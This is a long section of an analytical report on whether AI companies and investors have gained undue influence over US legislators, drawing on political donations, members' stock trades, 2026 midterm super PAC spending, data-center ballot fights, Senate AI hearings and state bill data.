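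Companies can also give through a political action committee (PAC) funded by their employees. Anthropic announced one in April 2026, which raised $119,019 and was expected to support candidates of both parties, while OpenAI had none. State rules on political giving can be looser. Days before the November 2026 election, Anthropic gave $900,000 to Democratic committees and voter-turnout efforts in California, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Anthropic’s $900,000 California Democrats donation explained* (2026), relaying a New York Post report. The state party got $525,000 and five county organizations got $45,000 each. Democrats control California's legislature, which wrote the safety law that Anthropic must follow. A gift to a whole party isn't tied to any bill, so it can't be checked against a particular vote.

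The most important gap in the records concerns nonprofits, which can spend on politics and generally don't have to name their donors. Anthropic gave $20 million to one, Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safety rules. The gift is public because Anthropic announced it, but a company could usually have kept a similar gift private. Birnbaum reported in *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* that the group had not disclosed at the time how much it had raised from anyone else.

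### Shares in the companies they oversee

Members of Congress can keep their shares when they take office and vote on matters that affect those shares. The Congressional Research Service's *Proposals to Limit Member of Congress Financial Activities* (2026) describes the disclosure rules, which require each member to file a yearly statement and report any trade above $1,000 within 45 days. The House Ethics Manual defends letting members keep their investments on the grounds that they legislate on the entire economy, so almost any investment could pose a conflict, and that forced sales might cut them off from economic interests they share with their constituents. The Senate is stricter with certain committee aides than with senators, requiring the aides to sell substantial holdings that their committee's actions could directly affect, unless the Ethics Committee approves another arrangement.

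More than two dozen members of Congress reported trading Nvidia shares in 2025, according to NOTUS's *Nvidia Won Trump’s Favor. These Federal Lawmakers Stand to Profit*. In June 2026, SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, sold shares to the public for the first time. Larreal's *Family of US Rep. Dan Meuser bought stock in Musk’s SpaceX* found that four members of committees that oversee the company's business, or their families, bought shares within days of the sale. The table lists some of the trades from both investigations.

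| Member | Position | Trades disclosed | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ro Khanna, Democrat | Represents Nvidia's district; senior Democrat on the House committee on China | Family bought Nvidia 10 times in 2025, once for $15,000 to $50,000 | The shares are in a diversified trust of his wife's family, which he doesn't control |
| Michael McCaul, Republican | Advocate of strong export controls on AI chips | Family sold hundreds of thousands of dollars of Nvidia in June 2025 | His wife alone owns the assets, and an outside manager trades them |
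| Gil Cisneros, Democrat | House Armed Services Committee | $15,000 to $50,000 of Nvidia in November 2025; $1,000 to $15,000 of SpaceX in June 2026 | Outside advisers run the portfolio (given for Nvidia; no reply on SpaceX) |
| John James, Republican | House Energy and Commerce Committee | Wife bought up to $50,000 of SpaceX on its first day of public trading | She bought it for their children, who are excited about space, through an ordinary broker |
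| Lisa McClain, Republican | Chairs the House Republican Conference | Husband traded hundreds of thousands of dollars of Nvidia in 2025; up to $250,000 of SpaceX in a private offering | Denied insider trading over the private offering, saying that with inside knowledge they would have bought far more |

The ranges make totals uncertain. Larreal gives the four SpaceX purchases as worth up to $130,000, but the total would be only about $32,000 if each was at the bottom of its usual reporting bracket. Reports can also come too late to matter, because a member can buy shares just before a committee vote and the public may not find out for six weeks, or longer if the member breaks the rule. McClain has broken it twice, according to NOTUS.

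Most of these explanations concern who decided to trade and, if true, are a good answer to the charge of insider trading. But the family gains if the price goes up, whoever bought the shares, and the member learns of the holding at the latest when reporting it. A qualified blind trust deals with this by having an independent trustee manage the assets without the owner's participation or knowledge. The diversified trust Khanna describes is different, since he has been disclosing its trades.

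The larger a member's holding, the more it could sway them. Suppose a new export rule would cut Nvidia's share price by 5%. A family with $50,000 of shares would lose $2,500, which is little next to a member's salary of $174,000 and probably matters less than annoying a few voters. Cleo Fields, a Louisiana Democrat, reported buying at least $4 million of Nvidia shares during 2025. If Fields had kept them all, the same rule would cost him $200,000. Most of the trades in the news are closer in size to $50,000 than to $4 million.

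Many other members own Nvidia through index funds and get far less attention for it. If Nvidia makes up 8% of a fund, a $500,000 investment in it includes a $40,000 stake in Nvidia. Most of the proposed trading bans would exempt diversified funds. This is reasonable, because someone who owns shares in every large company gains less from helping one at the expense of the others.

Owning a company's stock gives a legislator a self-serving motive, but that isn't capture in itself, because the company didn't create the motive unless it arranged for the legislator to own the stock. Private share sales need a closer look because the seller may choose the buyers, but nothing on record shows that SpaceX sought out McClain as an investor.

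### What members' portfolios show

Andrew Eggers and Jens Hainmueller studied the stockholdings of members of Congress from 2004 to 2008 and found that members favored companies based in their districts and companies that had donated to their campaigns. The average member's portfolio still underperformed the market by 2 to 3 percent a year. Members may buy shares in local companies because they know them, as other investors do, so the preference is weak evidence that they had secret information. But it makes their motives harder to separate, because a vote to protect the district's largest employer serves both the voters and a member who owns shares in it.

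The economists Shang-Jin Wei and Yifan Zhou reported in 2025 that members of Congress who reached leadership posts had traded stocks about as well as similar colleagues beforehand, but beat them by 47 percentage points a year afterwards. This is better evidence than a comparison of leaders with everyone else, because it rules out the explanation that good investors become leaders. But few people lead a party in Congress, and a handful of very successful stocks could account for much of an average that large. The result also concerns private gain. A leader who uses information from the job to buy shares is abusing the position, but may not have changed any policy to help the company.

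### Proposals to ban trading

By mid-June 2026, committees in this Congress had sent two bills on stock trading to the full chambers, and one narrower measure had taken effect.

| Measure | What it does | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| S. 1498 | Would bar members, spouses and dependent children from owning, buying or selling individual stocks and similar assets | Senate Homeland Security Committee approved it; reported in December 2025 |
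| H.R. 7008 | Would bar the same people from buying such assets, and let them sell after 7 to 14 days' public notice | House Administration Committee approved it; reported in February 2026 |
| S.Res. 708 | Bars senators and Senate staff from prediction markets, where people bet on events | Senate adopted it in April 2026 |

Speaker Johnson endorsed the House bill. Larreal reported in July that the House was due to vote on a similar proposal before its August recess. Any bill that hasn't become law will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

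H.R. 7008 would stop members from buying shares based on what they hear in briefings, but a member who already owned a million dollars of Nvidia stock could keep it and continue voting on chip exports. S. 1498 would remove that financial interest. The Senate bill therefore better addresses concerns about the oversight of AI companies, though it would also impose more on members' families.

### Trips, panels and new jobs

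In late May 2026 the ITI Institute, a nonprofit tied to the Information Technology Industry Council, flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin for three days of tours, dinners and briefings. They met executives from Google, Nvidia, Dell and other companies. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reports that the group included senior lawyers from the House Energy and Commerce subcommittee that handles AI and an aide to the Republican whip, Tom Emmer. Four days after the aides returned, two members of the House published a 269-page draft of a federal AI law that would preempt new state rules for three years. The council praised the draft.

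The timing looks bad, but hardly anyone writes 269 pages in four days, so most of the draft must have existed before the aides left. The trip could still have affected late changes, or how the aides would handle the bill afterwards. Finding out would require comparing drafts from before and after the trip, which are not public. House rules are stricter for trips paid for by groups that employ lobbyists, which gives trade associations a reason to sponsor travel through affiliated nonprofits.

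Party leaders also decide which members speak for the party on AI. In December 2025 Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, created a commission on AI and chose Ted Lieu, Josh Gottheimer and Valerie Foushee to lead it, with Zoe Lofgren and Frank Pallone as additional co-chairs. *The Democrats’ New AI Panel Is Led by Big Tech Allies* (Shaw and Moore, 2025) reports that Gottheimer held stock in large technology companies worth up to tens of millions of dollars. He had also cosponsored a bill to let financial firms test AI products under looser rules. Only one other House Democrat then serving had received more money from the internet industry over time than Lofgren.

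Expertise and geography could explain part of this. Lieu has a degree in computer science, Gottheimer worked at Microsoft before entering Congress, and Lofgren represents part of Silicon Valley. The Democrats who understand the industry are largely the same ones the industry likes, so the panel's membership is poor evidence of capture. That overlap doesn't make the panel a good overseer, though, and Jeffries could have added a member who knew the subject and had fewer ties to the companies.

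People also move from government to the industry. Former senator Kyrsten Sinema and former representative Garret Graves lead the AI Infrastructure Coalition, whose members include Meta, Microsoft and Google. The coalition had not appeared in lobbying filings as of February 2026, according to Tanglis and O'Grady. The law bars former senators from lobbying Congress for two years and former House members for one, but it lets them run a coalition or advise companies on strategy in the meantime. Ryan McConaghy, once a senior adviser to the Democratic Senate leader Chuck Schumer, is a partner at Forbes Tate, one of the 20 lobbying firms that earned the most from AI in 2025.

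Companies hire former legislators partly for their contacts and partly because they know how a bill moves. For the oversight of AI, it matters more whether the prospect of a job made them more lenient toward the industry while they were still in office. A member's financial statement must list any agreement about future employment, but a member who merely hopes for an offer has nothing to report. Evidence would therefore have to come from members' conduct. An example would be a finding that members who later joined the industry had grown friendlier to it in their last two years in office than similar members who left for something else.

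### Does the tie change the conduct?

A financial tie can't have caused a position that came before it, and much of the money in AI seems to go to people whose views were already established. Pete Ricketts had called for tight controls on chip exports before Public First's affiliated super PAC promised advertisements praising that record. The promise may still have given him a reason to keep that position.

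Members' stock trades don't consistently match their views. McCaul favors tight export controls even though his family has owned Nvidia shares. Cisneros bought SpaceX stock after loudly criticizing Elon Musk. Khanna would let Nvidia sell its less advanced chips to China, which suits the company, his district and his family's trust, but may also be his sincere judgment about trade. Brian Mast, a Florida Republican who isn't on NOTUS's list of traders, introduced a bill to restrict chip sales to China. These are only a few members whom reporters happened to ask, so their cases can't show that owning shares makes no difference on average.

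Nvidia's campaign on chip exports meets some of the conditions in Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. The company has clearly tried to change policy, and Mast says Nvidia was calling members of Congress asking them to vote against limits on sales. Policy moved in Nvidia's favor when President Trump allowed the sale of more advanced chips to China, but that was the president's decision, and members of both parties criticized it. Showing that Congress was captured would require evidence that members who had backed controls dropped their support after Nvidia contacted them.

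A fair comparison would cover all 535 members, including those with no shares, no donations from the industry and no large technology employer at home. It would account for party and district, and include cosponsored bills and questions in hearings as well as votes, since few AI bills reach the floor. S. 1498 would make this comparison easier by forcing every shareholder in Congress to sell at about the same time. If former Nvidia shareholders then became more supportive of export controls, and colleagues who had never owned the stock did not, the shares had probably been reducing their support. H.R. 7008 would help researchers much less, because members could keep the shares they already own.

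## Voters, districts and election spending

Sam Peltzman's theory predicts that politicians will do fewer favors for AI developers once people start voting on AI. The midterm elections of November 3, 2026 were the first large test of that prediction. Many voters were angry about data centers, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on, and Democrats used that anger against Republicans. Meanwhile, two networks of super PACs spent tens of millions of dollars on congressional races. Most of the money came from people and companies that build AI or invest in it.

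### Districts that host data centers

A data center brings construction work and tax revenue, but it also uses a lot of power and water and can be noisy. These benefits and harms often fall on different people. Suppose a congressional district has 300,000 households, and a data center pays $20 million a year in tax to one county with 20,000 of them. It also raises every household's power bill in the district by $60 a year, or $18 million in total. The district gains $2 million a year overall, but each household in the county comes out $940 ahead while the other 280,000 each lose $60. A legislator who wanted the most votes would therefore oppose the data center, even though the district's total gain is a reason to support it.

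In 2026, voters sided against the data center industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, even though on the figures above at least the host county should want a data center. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review of industrial projects.

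Power bills may matter less than the example assumes. In Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), survey researchers report that 65% of the 1,000 American adults they polled in August opposed data centers in their communities. Asked why, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and only 10% utility costs. Noise and strain on the water supply fall mainly on the host town, and a state can cancel much of the town's gain by giving the developer a tax break.

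The 40 measures also make the average town look more hostile than it is, because measures usually reach the ballot where people already oppose a project. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that 21 of the measures that passed were in Ohio and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules.

Politicians from places with many data centers campaigned on both sides:

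- In Ohio, Republican senator Jon Husted had voted for tax breaks for data center developers. His own party's Senate campaign committee called data centers an "anchor hanging around Husted's neck", as Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report. Husted lost to Sherrod Brown, who campaigned on the issue.
- In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott said the state would be the "epicenter of AI development", then promised to stop issuing data center permits as opposition grew. The state went on issuing some of them anyway. Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, who called the pause one "in name only" and promised a moratorium on construction.
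- Also in Texas, Chris Gober listed "ensuring America's AI dominance" among the main aims of his House campaign and won or reached the runoff in a crowded Republican primary.
- In Illinois, Jesse Jackson Jr. wanted his old district, much of it poor, to share early in the AI boom. He lost the Democratic primary.

Abbott's reversal is the best evidence here that voters can change a politician's position, because it came before the election. It also suggests that a politician can reverse a position without changing much of what the government does.

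The defeats are weaker evidence. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats and eight Senate seats in a year when voters were also unhappy about the war in Iran and the cost of living, so Husted and Abbott might have lost anyway. In the August survey, opponents of data centers were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. But people who already preferred Democrats could have picked up the view from Democratic advertisements. ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an Israeli account of an investigation by Politico, counts 659 Democratic advertisements that mentioned data centers in this election cycle and none between 2020 and 2024.

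The bigger difficulty for the oversight of AI developers is that local fights over data centers are mostly about land, water and noise. Only 13% of respondents in the August survey gave broad distrust of AI or its industry as a reason for opposing data centers. A legislator could satisfy other opponents by voting for a moratorium while still letting developers keep their safety tests private. A moratorium would, however, limit the computing power developers can buy. Texas has roughly a quarter of the US data center capacity due to open by 2030.

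### How much voters care about AI

An NBC News exit poll asked voters about data centers, according to Nazzaro and Frazin, or about AI and data centers together, according to other accounts. In the poll, 56% of voters called the issue "crucial" (23%) or a "major" factor (33%) in their vote for Congress. Under either description, it seems to have been one of the main issues of the election.

Other polls make the issue look less important. In Marquette's poll of Wisconsin voters' top concerns, data centers ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that data centers were not voters' most important issue, although large majorities opposed having one nearby.

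These results don't conflict. Someone asked about issues one at a time can call several of them major, while a ranking forces them to choose. Someone worried about the cost of living might also count data centers as a major factor because of their electricity bill. Neither kind of poll measures how many people would have voted differently if a candidate had taken the other side on AI, which is what politicians would most like to know.

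Support for AI regulation is broad. Ipsos found that 63% of Americans, and the same share of Republicans, wanted the federal government to play a stronger role in governing AI (cited in Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Warned Not to Upset Multi-Million Dollar AI Lobbyists*). But "a stronger role" could mean almost anything from protecting children from chatbots to licensing frontier models. Few voters have a view on which companies should have to publish their safety tests, or on whether a federal rule should override state ones. Elections can therefore push Congress to act on AI while leaving most of the details to people who follow them closely, including lobbyists.

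### The two networks

Leading the Future began in August 2025 with about $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Public First started in response, led by two former House members, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart. By summer its nonprofit arm had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News. Each network has one committee for Democrats and another for Republicans.

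The spending and results in the table come mostly from a Bloomberg story that NDTV Profit carried after the election.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light federal rules that override state AI laws | Stricter safety rules, with state laws kept unless Congress passes a comprehensive one |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
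| Candidates who won | 41 or 42 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Largest contest | $8 million against Alex Bores | $15 million for Alex Bores |

Bloomberg counted 41 winning candidates backed by Leading the Future, with two races undecided. One was the Mississippi Senate race, where the network supported the Republican incumbent, Cindy Hyde-Smith. She lost, according to CBS News' *Democrat Scott Colom wins Mississippi 2026 Senate race, flipping seat in upset* (2026). The other race could still bring the total to 42.

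The spending totals are less certain than the results. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) uses federal filings to put spending by industry-side committees at only $27.9 million, and by safety and populist committees together at $44.4 million. The totals are confusing partly because the networks move money between their own committees. Leading the Future's main committee had paid out $52.16 million by October 14, but $47 million of that went to other committees, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* (2026). Adding those transfers to the cost of the advertisements they paid for counts the same money twice. Bloomberg's figure may also include spending on state races, such as the $2 million or more that Leading the Future spent on the Florida governor's race.

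Both networks are small next to the largest individual donors. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the election and that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in all, mainly to Republicans. Meta planned to put $65 million into committees working on state races. A legislator might owe more to an AI investor through the party's own fundraising than through either network, and a count of AI super PAC spending would leave out that money.

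The networks spent most of their money before the end of summer. Sledge (2026) analyzed federal records for The Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, published on October 29, and found that they had spent $50.7 million in primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores. Only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending, roughly $3 million, had gone to contested general elections. Committees tied to Leading the Future eventually spent $4.8 million on one Senate candidate, Darline Graham of South Carolina, so the final share was higher, though still small.

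Sledge's sources think the networks pulled back because they had realized how unpopular AI was. Leading the Future's own explanation, reported in UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, is that money goes further in primaries, where it can make a candidate known and shape the candidate's approach to AI. Both explanations could be true. In a district that one party always wins, the primary effectively chooses the member, and far fewer people vote in it than in the general election.

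### The Bores primary

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and the main author of the state's AI safety law, ran for an open House seat in Manhattan. In November 2025, Leading the Future named him as its first target. He was far behind the leading candidates at the time (Weigel 2025, *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*).

The advertisements against Bores were about immigration. He had worked for Palantir, a data company with contracts from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), and mailings urged voters to "Reject Bores' hypocrisy on ICE". Bores said he had left Palantir because of that work. He also pointed out that Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir founder, had donated to Leading the Future, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*.

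Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores, and a committee started by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen spent nearly $2 million more. In June, Bores lost by a few thousand votes to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

There are at least three ways to read the result. Leading the Future's $8 million may have beaten Bores, since even a small effect would be enough in a race that close. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, argues instead that the attacks helped Bores. Bores was polling in single digits before them, and Calvin credits the backlash for his rise. But Bores's supporters were spending about $17 million as he rose, and nobody can say how much of the rise came from resentment of the attacks and how much from friendly advertisements. Or voters may have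 preferred Lasher for reasons unrelated to AI.

Whichever is right, AI policy in Congress probably changed little, because the winner also wanted safety rules. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that Leading the Future came to support the New York law after the governor obtained a weaker version. The group kept opposing Bores, which is consistent with wanting to make an example of him.

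The attack also cost Leading the Future donations. OpenAI employees objected, and Brockman dropped a plan to give the network a second $25 million. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the network had named, said in October that he would not give again.

### What a win rate leaves out

By early July, Leading the Future's candidates had won 25 of the 26 primaries decided, according to CNBC's count. Every candidate that Public First supported had also won, except Bores.

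Both often backed candidates who were likely to win anyway. In May, Leading the Future spent money supporting Kevin Hern in Oklahoma and Julia Letlow in Louisiana, Senate candidates who already had President Trump's endorsement and were favored to win (Fox News, *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*, 2026). In Montana, Al Olszewski lost a Republican House primary by 30 points after a super PAC that Brockman helped fund spent $877,000 supporting his opponent, Aaron Flint. "I got crushed," Olszewski told the Los Angeles Times (*'I got crushed'*, 2026). Flint, who went on to lose the general election, also had Trump's endorsement, which could account for much of his margin in the primary.

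A network's win rate can show very little about whether its spending affected elections. Suppose a network backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and eight who each have a 50% chance. It can expect 42 of the 48 to win even if it spends nothing. If its advertisements raise the chances of the eight by 10 percentage points each, which would be a large effect, it can expect 42.8 winners. Luck typically moves the total by about two in either direction, so nobody could detect the difference from the win count.

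The party a network supports can affect its win rate more than anything the network does. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) tracked $3.2 billion of outside spending in decided general elections and found that 44% of it had backed the winner. The share was 3% for SLF PAC, which supports Republicans for the Senate, and 100% for WinSenate, which supports Democrats. That gap is not good evidence that WinSenate bought better advertisements. Public First's results followed the same pattern. By Gage's account, the Democrats it backed won and the Republicans mostly lost.

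Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, a network of crypto super PACs that in 2024 backed the winner in 52 of the 61 races where it spent at least $100,000. In 2026, the crypto committee Defend American Jobs spent only 22% of its general-election money on the winning side.

Some of the spending on safe seats makes more sense as a way to get access. Kalla and Broockman's experiment suggests that donors get to meet higher-ranking people in congressional offices, and a member in a safe seat is likely to stay in office for years. Such a member would notice a large sum spent on supportive advertisements. Leading the Future spent roughly $600,000 on them for Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat in a safe seat whose stated position on AI is close to the network's.

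Winners don't always do what their backers hoped. Byron Donalds, whose campaign for governor of Florida received more than $2 million in support from Leading the Future, later supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, another of the group's top beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails and warned that AI could "destroy our kids".

### Threats that cost nothing

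A threat to spend money can change what legislators do even if nobody spends it. Suppose an industry group can afford to attack ten members of Congress, and each attack lowers its target's chance of reelection by 10 percentage points. Sponsoring a popular AI bill raises a member's chance by 2 points. If ten members sponsor the bill, each can expect an attack and a net loss of 8 points. If 100 sponsor it, each has a one in ten chance of an attack, which lowers a member's chance of reelection by 1 point on average, for a net gain of 1 point.

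Members who expect their colleagues to keep quiet have good reason to keep quiet too, so an election spending group can save its money. Spending records would look the same if the group had given up. Leading the Future finished the midterms with just over $20 million in the bank, which is consistent with either explanation.

There is some testimony that the threat worked for a while. Wilkins summarizes Financial Times reporting that party strategists advised Democrats not to antagonize groups that support the AI industry. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive group, described a "chilling effect" and said candidates would often find it easier to say nothing. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safety rules, said members of both parties were "scared" of a repeat of what crypto donors had done. But both men want stricter rules, and neither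 named a member who had dropped a bill.

By autumn the fear had faded, at least on data centers, and dozens of Democrats won on platforms hostile to the tech industry. After the election, Jacquez said members would be "much more frightened" of voters than of pro-AI spending.

Legislators who favor the industry now also have reason to fear election spending. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, two groups that want to make AI money unpopular, opposed ten candidates in the general election, and all ten lost. Most were Republicans in a terrible year for Republicans, so this record deserves the same skepticism as Leading the Future's. The Republicans' bad year can't explain the defeat of one target, though: Jimmy Gomez, a House Democrat from California. In a poll commissioned by Guardrails Alliance, about three-quarters of likely voters in three states said they would be less likely to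 support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC had helped. But most AI super PAC advertisements don't mention AI, so voters may not know.

A network that loses elections can still gain from having allies in Congress, because stopping a bill is much easier than passing one. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, noted after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. The federal law his own network wants also needs 60 votes, and state AI laws remain in force until it passes, so deadlock helps Public First more than it might appear.

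### One standard for both networks

Public First's aims are closer to what most voters tell pollsters they want, which can make its spending look less suspect. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture is whether an industry acted deliberately to move policy away from the public interest and toward its own. Both networks are plainly trying to move policy, and the main donors to both have a financial stake in the result.

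Andreessen Horowitz has billions of dollars in AI companies, including a large stake in OpenAI, and light national rules would lower those companies' costs. Strict safety rules would probably cost Anthropic less to follow than a rival that had done less safety work. *Big Tech goes down with GOP*, by McHugh, Sutton and colleagues, reports that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, was still warning after the election about regulatory capture by the top AI companies. Molly White, an independent researcher who tracks the spending, told NPR that the fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic" (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026).

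None of this makes either side's argument wrong. A patchwork of 50 state laws might be a bad way to regulate AI, and powerful models might need strict rules. The two networks disagree less than their advertisements suggest. Both support protections for children online, and Carson told CNBC that preemption would be natural if Congress passed a comprehensive law.

Majority support for regulation is a reason to think a strict rule isn't capture, but it doesn't show that voters support every provision. If Public First's allies wrote a rule that matched Anthropic's existing practices and was expensive for everyone else, the polls would not justify that advantage. Similarly, an exemption that mainly helped OpenAI would be suspicious even in a sensible national framework.

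Both networks also conceal some of their finances. Leading the Future names its main donors but has paid more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which hides the final recipients, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, filed a complaint in May, but the Federal Election Commission has too few members to act on it. Leading the Future says its methods are legal. Public First's nonprofit got half of its $80 million from Anthropic and has not named the donors of the other half.

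Anthropic made its gifts on the condition that they not pay for election work, but this may make little practical difference. Suppose a nonprofit raises $40 million from Anthropic and $40 million from others, and already planned to spend half on public education and half on elections. It can assign Anthropic's money to education and the rest to elections without changing its plans.

Both networks have also supported members with influence over AI policy. Leading the Future spent money to help reelect Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and praised him as one of its "proven legislative champions" on AI. A Public First committee spent more than $1.6 million supporting Valerie Foushee, the North Carolina Democrat who helps lead her party's House commission on AI, in a primary she narrowly won. Like Bores and Wiener, Obernolte and Foushee worked on AI before the networks spent money on their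 races. If either now supported a provision that they had previously opposed and that mainly benefited the donors, that would be stronger evidence that the money influenced them.

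## Hearings, committee referrals and accounts of industry influence

Lobbying reports and donor lists show who tried to reach legislators. Committee records show more of what the legislators then did, such as whom they invited to testify, which claims they repeated, which bills they moved and which hearings they never held. Researchers have also interviewed people close to AI policy and searched news coverage for signs of influence. The findings from all these sources depend heavily on who selected the material and how they interpreted it.

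### Six hearings on AI

In 2023 and 2024, when Democrats controlled the Senate, a Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut held six hearings titled "Oversight of AI". In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) reviewed about 15 hours of testimony to identify which ideas about AI the participants shared.

Leach sorted the witnesses by affiliation, marked passages, most about three lines long, and grouped them by theme. Industry witnesses and senators often said that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies are building it in line with American values. The table pairs some of the statements Leach quotes.

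| Theme | Industry witness | Senator |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Sam Altman of OpenAI, hearing 1: tools may one day help to cure cancer, but current systems can't | Blumenthal, hearing 2: AI has "enormously productive uses", such as curing cancer |
| Inevitability | William Dally of Nvidia, hearing 3: the genie is "already out of the bottle" | Cory Booker, New Jersey Democrat, hearing 1: "there's no way to put this genie in the bottle" |
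| American values | Rijul Gupta of Deep Media, hearing 5: Congress should avoid China's state-driven approach | Chris Coons, Delaware Democrat, hearing 1: AI should strengthen open markets and democracy |

Leach mainly argues that senators repeated industry claims and dropped the caveats. Blumenthal's remark about cancer is a clear example. Leach's other example, Dick Durbin, is weaker because Durbin kept the caveats. Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he had heard of AI's "positive potential" and that drug companies "could" use it to find treatments.

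Booker talked about the genie two hearings before Dally did, and Coons spoke four hearings before Gupta, so neither senator could have got the idea from the witness in the table. Coons may have been echoing Altman or IBM's Christina Montgomery, who both talked about protecting innovation at hearing 1. But the companies may equally have been telling senators what the senators already believed.

Leach looked for ideas that rested on faith in technological progress or on the industry's view of the public interest, and didn't count how often senators challenged either. Someone who searched the same 15 hours for skepticism might well find plenty. Blumenthal, for example, thought a pause in AI development wouldn't happen, but in the same remarks he compared the industry to a gold rush with hardly any law enforcement. In September 2023 he and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, also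 proposed a licensing system for advanced AI, which went much further than Montgomery's proposal to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

A belief that suits the industry can also be true. By December 2026, AP was describing frontier models that solve complex problems independently and expertly, though Leach treats the promised capabilities as hype. AI hasn't cured cancer, but a senator who expected a lot from it in 2023 was closer to the truth than Leach allows. Showing capture would require evidence that the industry's efforts made senators hold on to such a belief regardless of the facts.

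### Who the witnesses were

Leach writes that ten of sixteen participants were industry representatives, but also counts 21 people testifying in the same paper and names them all in its appendix. Leaving out whole hearings can't explain the difference of five, because each hearing had three or four witnesses. The appendix supports several different counts.

| Who counts as the tech industry | Witnesses | Share of 21 |
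|---|---|---|
| People the appendix labels only as tech industry | 8 | 38% |
| Also people it labels as both industry and research | 11 | 52% |
| Also former industry staff | 13 | 62% |

The widest count gives almost the same share as ten of sixteen, but it includes some of the industry's critics. William Saunders had left OpenAI's technical staff, and Helen Toner had left its board. Yoshua Bengio, whom the appendix labels as partly industry, had signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Even the eight labelled purely as industry had different interests. Only Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei ran frontier developers, and at least two others ran small companies that sell deepfake detection tools and would probably gain from strict rules.

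Ban and colleagues sorted witnesses at hearings from 1960 to 2018 by employer. By my count of the appendix, 12 of the 21 witnesses at these hearings worked for companies or trade associations, including three from the news media and broadcasting. That is 57%, compared with about 17% from 1960 to 2018. Another seven, or 33%, worked for universities or think tanks, compared with about 8% in the earlier period.

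Government officials make up a quarter of witnesses in the long run, but only one, New Hampshire's secretary of state, appeared in the six hearings. No federal agency was in charge of AI, so the subcommittee had few obvious officials to call. The long-run figures cover subjects such as defense and highways, where an agency nearly always exists. The early hearings on another new industry, such as cryptocurrency, would make a fairer comparison.

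### Where state bills stop

Khan, Akengin and colleagues, in *The Bottleneck in AI Governance* (2026), studied 1,419 AI bills from all 50 states between 2017 and 2026. Their two-stage model estimates what gets a bill to a floor vote and then, among bills that reach one, what gets a bill enacted. Referral to a specialist committee was the main barrier to a floor vote, and bipartisan support decided whether a bill then became law. States enacted AI laws at eight times the federal rate.

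A specialist committee may block most of its AI bills for reasons other than industry influence. In a hypothetical state, 60 AI bills go to a technology committee, which lets six reach the floor, and 40 go to other committees, which let 16 through. The technology committee may be protecting companies that give money to its members. It may be screening carefully, because its members notice unworkable definitions that others would miss. Or it may have four staff and a ten-week session, so that nobody reads most of the 60 bills. The counts would be the same in each case, so telling the explanations apart would take more detailed evidence.

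| Explanation | Bills that companies oppose | Bills that companies want | Effect of hiring more staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | Die far more often than others | Mostly move | Small |
| Careful screening | Die if they are badly written | Die if they are badly written | More bills return in better form |
| Overload | Die about as often as others | Die about as often as others | More bills get a hearing |

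The bills may also differ before they reach a committee. A bill to set up a task force may go to a general committee and pass easily, while one that makes developers liable for harm goes to a specialist committee. Brookings' *Analyzing the passage of state level AI bills* found that bills on responsible governance, which mostly concern how government operates, passed most often (44 of 114). Brookings suspects they met little ideological resistance. Companies also had little reason to fight them.

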